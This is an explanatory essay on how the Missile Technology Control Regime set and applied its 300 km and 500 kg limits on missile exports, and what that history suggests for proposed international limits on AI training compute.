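# The Missile Technology Control Regime's range and payload limits as a model for limits on AI training

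## What is the Missile Technology Control Regime, and why compare it with limits on AI training?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement under which 35 governments apply the same export rules to missiles, drones and the technology that goes into them. Its central rule is that members refuse, except on rare occasions, to export a rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, which was the founders' working definition of a nuclear-capable missile. The same rule covers rockets that put satellites into orbit.

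Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want governments to agree to a comparable numerical limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of this field, places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". By contrast, governments in the missile regime have tried for almost forty years to maintain numerical limits on a technology with large civilian uses, and they have done so without a treaty.

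### An arrangement among exporters

The G7 governments (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began negotiating the regime in secret in 1983, according to Brockmann, Bromley and Héau's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They announced it on 16 April 1987, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. At first they wanted only to slow the spread of missiles for nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members widened the aim to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The rules have never covered manned aircraft, although bombers can also deliver nuclear weapons.

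The regime's members are called partners. Most of Western Europe joined in the early 1990s, then Russia, Brazil and South Africa in 1995. India, in 2016, is the only country to have joined since Bulgaria in 2004, because partners take every decision by consensus and a single government can keep an applicant out. Brockmann and colleagues report that Russia has refused every EU or NATO applicant since Bulgaria, that Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years, and that several partners, including the United States, oppose China, which applied in 2004. A government that cannot or does not want to join may still pledge to follow the rules, which makes it an adherent. Under a formal procedure the partners set up in 2014, the state notifies them in writing, needs nobody's approval, and promises to follow later changes to the rules. By 2022 three states had used this procedure.

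The regime has very little institutional structure. The MTCR's website describes it as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legal obligations and has no provisions for checking compliance. If one partner doubts another's conduct, the two discuss it between themselves. The regime has no secretariat; the French foreign ministry circulates the papers. The chair rotates among volunteers, and in 2010/11 and 2018/19 nobody volunteered, which left the partners without a host for their annual meeting. National governments impose any penalties. The United States has used sanctions against China over trade in the controlled items, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), even though China is not a partner and had only agreed, in 1992, to follow the rules.

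Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are each covered by a treaty, but Brockmann and colleagues point out that no treaty establishes that the spread of missiles is wrong or gives the regime's partners a mandate to prevent it.

### One export decision, step by step

Partners and adherents work from two texts. The Guidelines set out the export policy, and the Equipment, Software and Technology Annex lists the items it covers. For example, if a foreign space agency wants to buy the first stage of a launcher (a rocket that puts satellites into orbit) from an Italian manufacturer, the manufacturer applies to the Italian government for an export licence. The other partners play no part at this point.

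Italian officials first check whether the item is on the Annex, which gives technical parameters for each entry. If it isn't, the sale may still need a licence. Since 2003 partners have had to keep "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter needs permission even for unlisted goods once the authorities have warned it that the goods may help to deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who knows of such a use but hasn't been warned has to report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

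Rocket stages are on the Annex, so the officials have to decide which category they belong to. The choice matters a great deal, as the MTCR summary of the two lists shows.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets and drones | Able to carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km | Other systems with a range of at least 300 km, whatever the payload |
| Parts and equipment | Rocket stages, engines, guidance systems, re-entry vehicles, warhead mechanisms, and the factories for Category I goods | Propellants, structural materials, navigation and flight-control equipment, test facilities, computers and much else with uses outside missiles |
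| Treatment of exports | Strong presumption of denial; no exports of factories at all | Case by case, with a strong presumption of denial if the goods seem meant for weapons of mass destruction |

Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that contains an item from Category I, the stricter category, is also Category I unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate that item. The stage in the Italian example comes from a launcher well above the threshold and belongs in Category I.

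The officials now start from a "strong presumption of denial", which means that they refuse the sale unless they have a reason to approve it. The Guidelines apply this presumption "regardless of their purpose", so the buyer's plans for weather satellites do not lift it. Italy may approve the sale only on a rare occasion, and only if the buyer's government gives binding undertakings (a promise from the space agency is not enough) and the Italian government takes responsibility for every step necessary to keep the stage to its stated use. If the space agency had ordered a factory for making rocket stages, the officials would have to refuse, because such factories are the only exports that the partners have ruled out altogether.

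The buyer's government promises to use the item only for the stated purpose. It also promises that, without Italy's consent, it will not modify or copy the item, or pass on the item or any copy or derivative of it. Officials weigh these promises against the state and aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the stage would add to a possible weapon, whether other agreements apply, and whether terrorists might get hold of the item. They give less weight to a promise from a government with a half-finished ballistic missile programme than to the same promise from a government with none.

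Italy then decides alone. The Guidelines leave each transfer to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, and other partners have no vote on it. Membership does not help the buyer much, since the same rules cover sales to partners and outsiders, and the partners have stated that joining entitles nobody to receive technology. Each government also judges for itself how strong a "strong presumption" is. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, set out a new American reading of the phrase for one class of drones while he was assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject.

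If Italy refuses, it reports the refusal to the other partners through a protected database, which France runs. The refusal triggers the no-undercut rule, so if the space agency then takes its order to a manufacturer in Spain, the Spanish government must consult Italy before it considers the sale. Strictly, the rule requires only consultation, though the US government treats it as a commitment to honour other members' refusals. The rule also protects the refuser's commercial interests, and a government is more likely to turn down a valuable contract if a neighbour won't take it instead.

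The rule does not bind suppliers outside the regime. Brockmann and colleagues count eight regime partners among the 13 states that exported newly built missiles with a range above 280 km between 1987 and 2021. The space agency could still try to buy from the other five.

### Training compute, the frontier and open weights

Rocket stages, like most items in the Annex, are dual-use goods, meaning they have both military and civilian applications. Software can also be dual-use. An AI model that finds flaws in a company's code for engineers to fix may find the same flaws for an attacker.

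The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's outputs are from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

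Ten thousand chips, each completing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of its 2023 successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase in four years. He thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030, in a data centre that would use as much electricity as a city of a million people.

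Several governments have set compute thresholds in their AI rules, usually to require developers to report training runs above them or test the resulting models. A training limit is stricter because it prohibits runs above the threshold.

Belfield uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that are trained with the most compute to date and may endanger national security. Other writers mean the most capable models at a given time. By either definition, today's frontier model will be an ordinary one in a few years. A near-frontier model is one that comes close to the strongest in existence. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

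### Why the missile case invites comparison

In both cases, a number replaces a judgement about danger. Officials applying the regime do not have to agree on whether a rocket is threatening; they can check how far it flies and with what load. Belfield gives a similar reason for using compute in AI rules. Governments would rather regulate what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training, by which time somebody may have stolen or misused the model. Developers, however, plan the size of a training run in advance.

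Civilian uses complicate both kinds of limit. Under the Guidelines, the controls are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. This concession is narrow because the partners themselves regard the technology in a space launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. The problem would be greater for a limit on AI training, since a large AI model is not built for a single purpose.

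Much of the technology has already spread. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that missiles and drones have become "widely available weapons of choice" and that the conditions of 1987 have largely disappeared. A training limit agreed today would likewise come after developers had published many capable models.

Most people who look for precedents for AI turn to nuclear weapons, but missiles may be a better comparison in one respect. Nuclear controls work in part because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent input that suppliers can withhold, and that computing power is only the closest thing to one. Missiles seem to lack one too, since the regime's long Annex covers items ranging from propellants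 to analogue-to-digital converters. However, Belfield observes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If he is right, chips are easier to withhold than most nuclear equipment, and probably easier than most missile parts.

One obvious weakness of the comparison is that the regime restricts what governments let their companies sell abroad, while a training limit would restrict what a state does at home.

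### How writers on AI have used the regime

AI governance researchers have mostly mentioned the regime in passing, so for now any lessons for limits on AI training are inferences from missile history, with little published work to support them.

Belfield comes as near as anyone to using the regime as a model for AI limits. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell advanced AI chips only to states that comply with international safeguards. A footnote lists the regime as an analogue, along with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological goods) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). But he models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that accepted the safeguards would be allowed to buy chips, whereas the missile regime offers no such bargain, since even full partners have no claim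 on each other's technology.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five security agreements to find lessons for AI: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement. For each they ask what powers it has, who governs it and what happened when a state broke the rules. They do not include the missile regime, but Wassenaar is similar, since both work by consensus and have no inspectors. They mainly conclude that verification is essential, and they attribute the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention to its lack of verification. If they are right, the missile regime ought to have done badly too, because it has no inspectors.

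Some proposals do include a limit on AI training. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "pause button" enforced by FLOP caps, licensing and chip registries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It does not discuss the Missile Technology Control Regime, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because Hatz searched specifically for works on the nuclear domain. She finds that researchers often learn most from the ways a precedent does not fit AI, since it is useful to know that a policy that worked for another technology would not work for AI.

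The regime is usually a side topic, as in a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the differences between nuclear technology and AI. The article mentions the regime once, as one of the obstacles to acquiring a missile that could carry a warhead. Reactors, centrifuges and missiles are large, so other governments tend to notice when they cross a border, whereas the file that holds a trained AI model can cross unseen.

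## How were 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms chosen, and what do they catch?

In November 1982 President Reagan signed a directive that made it American policy to hinder the spread of foreign missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Before governments could agree to stop selling such missiles, they had to decide which missiles counted. The likely buyers had not yet built any warheads, and some said their rockets were for launching satellites. Reagan's officials therefore looked for properties of the rocket itself, which they could check without knowing the buyer's intentions.

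### The Pentagon meeting of June 1983

*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) is a first-hand account of the negotiations. Richard Speier joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office, and he worked on the regime for the next ten years. Vann Van Diepen, who led the American government's work on the regime for most of the years from 1991 to 2016, warns in a foreword that the paper reflects its author's perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". That dislike probably has little bearing on the range and payload limits, since Speier traces them to a meeting inside the Pentagon.

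On 3 June 1983, a Defense Department working group tentatively defined the nuclear-capable missiles it wanted to control as those that could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km with a "circular error probable" of 10 km. This means that half the missiles fired would land within 10 km of the target. CSIS, the Washington think tank, reprints Speier's explanation of where each figure came from.

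The payload figure came from a staff member of Z Division, a non-proliferation group inside the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload likely to come from "proliferators of concern" in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The working group chose 500 kg, near the bottom of that range. This was cautious, because a lower limit covers more missiles, but a 450 kg warhead would still have fallen below it. The estimate was a medium-term forecast, and the regime has now used it for four decades.

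For range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A military planner there would want to keep the missiles well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which seemed to require a range of about 300 km. This was a judgement about what planners would find useful. A nuclear missile with a much shorter range could still do harm, because Seoul is only about 50 km from the demilitarised zone.

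The accuracy figure assumed a 20-kiloton warhead, roughly as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, aimed at a spread-out city. The group estimated that the damage would fall significantly if the warhead missed by about 10 km or more.

The group also proposed forbidding exports of complete missiles, of complete factories for making them, and possibly of major subsystems. A buyer would then have to assemble a missile from small parts, which the group expected to be difficult. Most of what is now Category I follows this proposal.

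The seven founding governments had agreed on the parameters by 1985, and their public explanations differ slightly from Speier's. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) cites a Canadian government release which says that new nuclear states would probably begin with heavy, crude weapons, and that 300 km matches the distances in most of the regions where someone might use nuclear missiles. Speier (1997) told senators in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* that 300 km was the strategic distance in the most compact regions. Speier's version explains the number better, since a limit based on typical distances would leave the compact regions uncovered. But the Canadian release adds that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure on which to build international controls. This probably also influenced the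 choice, because seven governments with competing aerospace industries had to accept the figure.

### Why accuracy dropped out

When the founders announced the regime, they defined a controlled missile by range and payload alone. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the American version of the common text, contains no accuracy requirement for complete rockets. Neither that document nor the later Annex gives a reason for leaving accuracy out.

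The 10 km figure did survive in the rule on guidance sets. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), which includes the Annex as it stood in July 1994, puts a missile's guidance set in Category I if it can keep errors within 3.33 per cent of the range (for example, 10 km at 300 km). American export rules still use the same percentage.

The partners controlled large rockets whatever their accuracy and applied the accuracy test to the guidance set. One likely reason is that a buyer can obtain a rocket and its guidance separately. If inaccurate rockets had been exempt, a supplier could have sold a large one with crude guidance, and the buyer could have fitted a better set from elsewhere.

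Accuracy is also hard to establish. The error figure is a median, so an outsider would need to watch many test flights to estimate it, and a seller could claim that the missile is less accurate than it is. The criterion would have excluded few missiles anyway, because one that misses by more than 10 km at a range of 300 km is of little use, and few governments would spend money on it.

### A 257 km missile that can fly 432 km

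Range and payload are easier to check, but a missile's range depends on its payload. With a lighter payload, the missile is moving faster when its engine burns out and flies farther, so its seller can choose which of many pairs of range and payload to advertise.

Take a single-stage missile with 4,000 kg of propellant and 1,000 kg of structure. Its engine has a specific impulse of 240 seconds. Specific impulse measures how much push an engine gets from its propellant, and multiplying it by the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) gives the speed of the exhaust, here 2,354 metres per second. The rocket equation then gives the speed that the missile gains:

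speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass at launch ÷ mass when the propellant has run out)

Gravity and air resistance take away about 1,000 metres per second. If v is the remaining speed, the missile flies roughly v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula assumes a projectile fired at 45 degrees over flat ground, which is good enough at these distances.

With a 1,000 kg warhead, the missile weighs 6,000 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the propellant runs out, a ratio of 3. Its speed gain is 2,587 metres per second before losses and 1,587 after them, which gives it a range of 257 km, so the manufacturer can honestly offer it as a 257 km missile.

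If the buyer then replaces the warhead with a 500 kg one, without changing the engine, tanks or guidance, the missile's mass is 5,500 kg at launch and 1,500 kg at burnout, a ratio of 3.67. It keeps 2,059 metres per second and flies 432 km. The two lower rows of the table give the same calculation for a missile with half the propellant and half the structure.

| Missile | Payload | Mass at launch | Mass after burn | Speed after losses | Range |
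|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1,000 kg | 6,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,587 m/s | 257 km |
| Full size | 500 kg | 5,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 2,059 m/s | 432 km |
| Half size | 500 kg | 3,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,587 m/s | 257 km |
| Half size | 250 kg | 2,750 kg | 750 kg | 2,059 m/s | 432 km |

The full-size missile belongs in Category I because the rule covers any rocket "capable of delivering" at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, and by the same formula this missile could carry about 844 kg to 300 km. The warhead that the seller proposes to supply does not affect the classification.

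The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) uses "capable of" to describe equipment that is suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured, modified or specified it for that purpose. A separate note tells governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload when they review a sale. This trade-off was the central issue in a dispute between the United States and China over China's M-11 missile.

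Other definitions in the Annex address other ways of understating a missile's capability. Officials calculate range from the design, assuming full tanks and the trajectory that takes the missile farthest. If the manufacturer promised to load only 3,200 kg of propellant, the missile would fly about 291 km with a 500 kg warhead, but officials would still use the full 4,000 kg and get 432 km. They also ignore operating restrictions and the range of the data link. For drones they count the one-way distance, so a reconnaissance drone that can fly 160 km out and 160 km back has a range of at least 320 km.

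Payload also needs a careful definition, because a designer could otherwise reclassify part of the load as part of the missile. If the re-entry vehicle (the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere) separates from the rocket, officials count its full weight as payload. A missile that carries 400 kg of explosive in a separating 150 kg re-entry vehicle therefore has a payload of 550 kg.

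According to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*, the regime's members did not define "range" or "payload", or say how to calculate them, until they met in Warsaw in September 2002, fifteen years after the regime began. This mattered particularly for cruise missiles, which fly farther at high altitude because they burn less fuel in the thin air. A supplier could make a missile look much less capable by quoting its low-altitude range.

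The "capable of" rule also catches weapons that were not designed to deliver nuclear warheads. An interceptor, which destroys incoming missiles, needs a powerful rocket to lift a small payload very fast. The Nautilus Institute published a calculation of how far an American naval interceptor would fly if it carried 500 kg instead of its usual payload, to check whether exporting it would breach the regime's limit. The analyst had to guess some of the missile's specifications because they were not public. CSIS reports that a strict American reading of the regime used to stop Israel from exporting its Arrow 3 interceptor, on the grounds that a buyer could turn the booster into an offensive missile. Germany is now buying it after years of opposition from the State Department.

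### Smaller missiles and the intent test of 1993

The half-size missile in the table can carry 500 kg only 257 km, so it falls outside Category I. A buyer with a 250 kg warhead could still use it to hit a target 432 km away.

In 1987, the American summary of Category II listed propellants, materials, instruments and test equipment, but no complete missiles. By July 1994 the Annex also included Item 19, for complete systems below the Category I line. It covers those with a maximum range of at least 300 km, according to the American government's MTCR Annex Handbook (2017). The half-size missile therefore needs a licence but does not face an automatic presumption of denial.

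The partners had made a larger change shortly before, when they decided to cover chemical and biological weapons as well. The 1987 Guidelines had applied the strong presumption of denial only to Category I. New Guidelines carried out the partners' decision, and the United States applied them from 7 January 1993. A chemical or biological warhead can be far lighter than a crude nuclear one. Ozga points out that such warheads fit on small rockets well below 500 kg and 300 km, so the old limits offered little protection against them.

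The partners could have lowered the limits, but Ozga observes that regime members regularly exported smaller missiles to countries outside it, and a lower threshold would have put those sales at risk. Instead, they added a test of intent that applies to "any missiles (whether or not in the Annex)", however short their range. If an exporting government judges, on "all available, persuasive information", that the buyer intends to use a missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction, it must apply the same strong presumption of denial as for Category I.

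The partners also added the words "regardless of their purpose" to the rule for Category I, which had not included them in 1987. Since then the regime has had one rule that applies whatever the buyer's intentions and another that applies whatever the missile's capabilities. Speier described the two rules in almost these terms in his Senate testimony.

The intent test covers weapons that fall below the numerical limits, but it is much harder to apply. Suppose a state that may have a chemical weapons programme orders rockets with a range of 120 km. The supplier's government needs intelligence on that programme and has to decide how much evidence is persuasive. Another government with the same evidence and a struggling arms industry might decide differently, and no one could show that it had broken the rule. By contrast, anyone who knows the weight and engine performance of the full-size missile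 in the table can work out that it belongs in Category I.

### How well the numbers have tracked the danger

The two limits worked fairly well in 1987, partly because there were few missiles to classify. CSIS notes that the Scud, a Soviet missile that Moscow had sold across the Middle East, was the only widely spread complete ballistic missile above the limits. Most other missiles had shorter ranges or belonged to a handful of advanced states.

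The limits also worked because missiles were inaccurate. A ballistic missile that lands a kilometre from its target does little military damage with ordinary explosives, so a state that spent heavily on such missiles probably wanted to arm them with something more destructive. CSIS describes a ballistic missile programme as, for many years, the best single indicator that a state wanted nuclear weapons. Speier made a similar argument in 1997 about the Soviet SS-4, which had a range of around 2,000 km and which he thought too inaccurate to be effective without a warhead of mass destruction. The indicator was never perfect, since Egypt and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 1973.

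Since then the threshold has become both too lenient and too strict. It is too lenient towards states that can make lighter warheads. The Livermore estimate was about what new nuclear states could manage within a limited period, and weapons designers generally make their warheads smaller as they gain experience. A state with a 250 kg warhead could deliver it with the half-size missile, just as the states that the working group had in mind could deliver theirs with the full-size one. The intent test applies to the sale of a half-size missile only if the exporter knows or suspects what the buyer is building.

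The threshold also catches a growing number of missiles that their owners want for conventional war. A missile accurate enough to hit a particular building is useful even with ordinary explosives. *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event* (Van Diepen, 2018) said that China had led the way in using large numbers of missiles above the regime's limits for tasks usually given to manned aircraft, with Iran following. Van Diepen expected other countries to see the appeal, including American allies that pose no realistic nuclear threat, and thought this could gradually put pressure on the regime's rules.

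A CSIS paper goes further, arguing that missiles are no longer reliable signs of nuclear ambition and that the United States should supply them to its close allies. The paper advocates loosening the regime, and its argument is more about the drawbacks of refusing sales than the accuracy of the measurement. A missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km can still carry a crude nuclear warhead, as it could in 1987. However, many more governments now have an ordinary military reason to want such missiles, so a presumption of denial turns away more buyers who have no interest in nuclear weapons. Van Diepen sees the same trend but considers the existing controls adequate in principle because they apply whatever the warhead. He worries that any exception for drones will become a precedent for missiles with conventional warheads.

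The thresholds have suited drones worst. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017), most drones in the 1980s were either one-way targets for testing missile accuracy or surveillance aircraft with a very short range, so it was reasonable to treat them like missiles. A modern surveillance drone may need to carry heavy cameras and radar for a day or more, which requires a lot of fuel and a large airframe. It therefore easily exceeds both thresholds, even though it flies slowly and returns from its flights, while a manned aircraft doing the same work is exempt.

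By 2020 the American official in charge of the subject had said in a speech, published as New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, that the benchmark "has not held up well" for unmanned aircraft. That year the United States began to treat selected drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km per hour (Congressional Research Service, 2020), and it has since loosened its interpretation of the rules further. The 800 km per hour limit in effect added a third threshold, alongside range and payload, to separate drones from missiles.

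### Why the numbers have lasted

Despite these problems, the thresholds for complete missiles are the same today as in 1987. One reason is that they are physical quantities, which mean the same to every government. Engineering progress has not changed what it takes to send 500 kg a distance of 300 km. The Livermore forecast may be out of date, but officials can still apply the number that came from it in the same way.

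A seller can calculate a missile's range and payload before it signs a contract, because it knows the weight, fuel and engine, and the licensing officer can repeat the calculation. Foreign governments can watch test flights and estimate a missile's performance from its size. These estimates are sometimes rough, as the Nautilus Institute's guesses about the naval interceptor were. But disagreements are limited to a few technical quantities, and most missiles are far enough from the limits that the uncertainty doesn't matter.

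The rule is short enough for politicians and diplomats to remember, which has helped it spread beyond export licensing. Van Diepen considers one of the regime's main achievements to be that the two numbers have become a general standard for which missiles are a problem to possess. He is a former official who spent decades on the regime, so he has an interest in thinking so. But CSIS, which wants to dismantle much of the regime, agrees that the threshold became a kind of international norm, vaguely acknowledged even by states that broke it.

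The requirement for consensus has probably protected the numbers as well. Any one of the 35 partners can block a change, and when the United States proposed taking some drones out of Category I, more than a decade before Van Diepen spoke, the others turned it down. Van Diepen thought they were right, because the proposal was premature. He also pointed out that the partners had rewritten the rules when they agreed on the need, as they did for chemical and biological weapons. They did so by adding a new test, without changing the two numbers.

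## Does the regime limit having missiles, or only selling them?

The regime limits only selling missiles. The MTCR Guidelines govern transfers "to any destination beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control". They don't limit how many missiles a partner may own, how far those missiles may fly or whether it may design better ones. The United States, Britain, France and Russia have all been partners while keeping nuclear missiles that fly thousands of kilometres. CSIS notes that the founders could also continue missile cooperation under existing treaties, including the American supply of Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain.

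When Italy refuses to sell a rocket stage abroad, an Italian manufacturer loses a contract, but it may still build the same stage for an Italian rocket. A supplier control therefore reduces a partner's exports, while a development limit stops a state from building the technology even for itself. A training limit would be a development limit, because it would stop a company from training a large model in its own country for its own customers. The regime mainly restricts countries that don't yet have long-range missiles, and the governments that wrote its rules gave up little. A training limit would mainly restrict the countries with the strongest AI industries, and it could not work without their agreement. The fact that 35 governments accepted the regime is therefore poor evidence that they would accept a training limit.

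The partners came closest to limiting possession when they set a condition for new members that the founders had never faced. *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, Speier's essay from the mid-1990s, describes an unwritten policy that applicants had to end the programmes the regime was meant to stop. This policy helped persuade Argentina to dismantle its Condor ballistic missile. In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed relaxing it, so that an applicant would have to give up only "offensive ballistic missiles" and could keep its other rockets and its drones.

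### Speier's case against a missile treaty

Some critics wanted to replace the regime with a treaty binding every country, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Speier's essay discusses three such proposals. A "Global INF" would have bound all states to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 1992, a group of American arms controllers proposed banning all ballistic missiles. Canada wanted to ban ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 5,500 km.

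Speier objected that all of them confused nonproliferation with disarmament. Nonproliferation aims to stop a weapon from spreading beyond the states that already have it, which a few suppliers can do through informal cooperation without treating all countries alike. Disarmament aims to reduce the number of weapons, and states that give up weapons want a binding treaty with the same rules for everyone. Speier thought that the regime worked because it attempted only nonproliferation, and that a treaty would weaken it.

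One reason was that parties to a treaty insist that it permits whatever it does not forbid. Suppose a Global INF had set its lower limit at 500 km. The regime's partners would normally refuse to sell a missile able to carry 500 kg over 400 km, but a government that wanted to sell one could have argued that the treaty allowed the sale and, unlike the regime, was law. Speier called this "venue shopping" and thought it had already begun elsewhere, since Iran and other non-aligned countries were complaining that the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group contradicted the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

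A broader treaty could have closed that gap. But Speier doubted that any treaty could deal well with components, because the same part may go into an air-defence missile or a ballistic missile. The partners handle such cases through judgement and consultation. A treaty would need a clear rule or a body with authority to settle disputes. Inspectors who could tell the two uses apart would also learn a good deal about how to build missiles.

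Under universal membership, states without missiles would also be giving up a future option, and Speier expected them to ask for something in return, as they had in the NPT. Article 4 of that treaty promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. He wrote that some members have used this promise to justify facilities that bring them within days or weeks of a nuclear weapon. In a missile treaty, the equivalent demand would be for space launchers, and a country that can build those can build ballistic missiles. The Americans who wanted to ban ballistic missiles already planned to offer launcher technology to every state that signed.

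Speier thought that even negotiating a missile treaty could do harm. The regime took more than four years to negotiate, the NPT about seven and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than ten. During such long negotiations, he argued, governments avoid offending the countries they are negotiating with, small nonproliferation offices have little time for individual exports, and sellers hurry to finish their deals before the new rules apply. He gave no figures for these effects, and he was defending a regime he had helped to create. Governments never negotiated a missile treaty, so nobody can check his prediction.

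Speier's argument about missiles has fairly obvious counterparts in AI. A ban on training runs above a certain size would imply that smaller runs were acceptable, including any that produced a dangerous model. States without leading AI companies would probably want chips or access to models in exchange for signing, and Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement already offers them chips. A training limit does not fit neatly into Speier's distinction between nonproliferation and disarmament, though. It would resemble nonproliferation in leaving existing models alone, but it would also bind the leading states, as disarmament does, so its members would probably need the treaty and inspectors that the regime's founders chose to do without.

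### The case for equal rules

Supporters of a universal treaty object that the regime is unfair. Smith (2001), in *The MTCR and the Future of Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation*, called it a cartel that denies outsiders a technology some members have in abundance, and he borrowed another scholar's phrase for it, "arms control for them". In 2000 India told the United Nations that the world needed a "global, inclusive, non-discriminatory" arrangement. Pakistan complained that states with thousands of missiles wanted to stop developing countries from building them for self-defence. That November the General Assembly voted 97 to 0, with 65 abstentions, for an expert study of missiles, which Iran had proposed. Russia and South Africa were the only regime partners to vote in favor.

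Fairness has practical value because governments are more willing to enforce rules they helped write. Speier accepted that a treaty would have this advantage and could provide for verification, which the regime lacks, but he objected that its drawbacks would be too great.

Smith thought the regime was failing anyway. A supplier control works only while the suppliers belong to it, and by 2001 some had been outside it for some time. Each refused sale also leaves a buyer with money to spend, which tempts new sellers into the market. He suggested that Iran might follow North Korea in exporting missiles, and that suggestion has held up well, since CSIS reports that both countries have become suppliers of missile technology to Russia.

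Russia proposed its own scheme, the Global Control System. Governments would notify one another of missile launches, and states that renounced ballistic missiles would receive access to satellite launches and guarantees against missile attack with weapons of mass destruction. The United States supported the notifications and dismissed the incentives as "infeasible". But the offer of launches would have met part of Speier's objection. He had pointed out that a country can benefit from satellites without owning the rocket, by paying someone else to launch them.

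Even Smith did not think a worldwide ban was realistic. Few governments would believe the five permanent members of the Security Council if they promised to eliminate their missiles, and a regional ban would require India and Pakistan, for instance, to give up their missiles while other countries kept theirs. He saw more promise in a code of conduct that the regime's partners had drafted in 2000, which would have states explain their missile and space policies and give notice of launches. But he worried that a state could make its missile programme look respectable simply by signing. The code became the Hague Code of Conduct in 2002, and it doesn't forbid anyone to build missiles.

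### South Korea's missile guidelines

Individual states have accepted limits on the missiles they build. In 1979 South Korea, which wanted American missile technology, agreed with the United States not to develop ballistic missiles with a range above 180 km or a payload above 500 kg. Washington wanted to keep South Korea from building a nuclear force, according to *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021). South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme until the mid-1970s.

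Over the next 42 years the two governments loosened the guidelines four times and then abolished them. The table draws mainly on the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020).

| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km, 500 kg | American technology in exchange for restraint |
| 2001 | 300 km, 500 kg | South Korea joined the regime |
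| 2012 | 800 km, 500 kg | Two North Korean attacks in 2010, on a warship and an island |
| 2017 | 800 km, any payload | Rapid progress in North Korea's missile programme |
| 2020 | Unchanged, but solid-fuel space launchers became legal | Cheaper launches of surveillance satellites |
| 2021 | None | Agreement between Presidents Biden and Moon |

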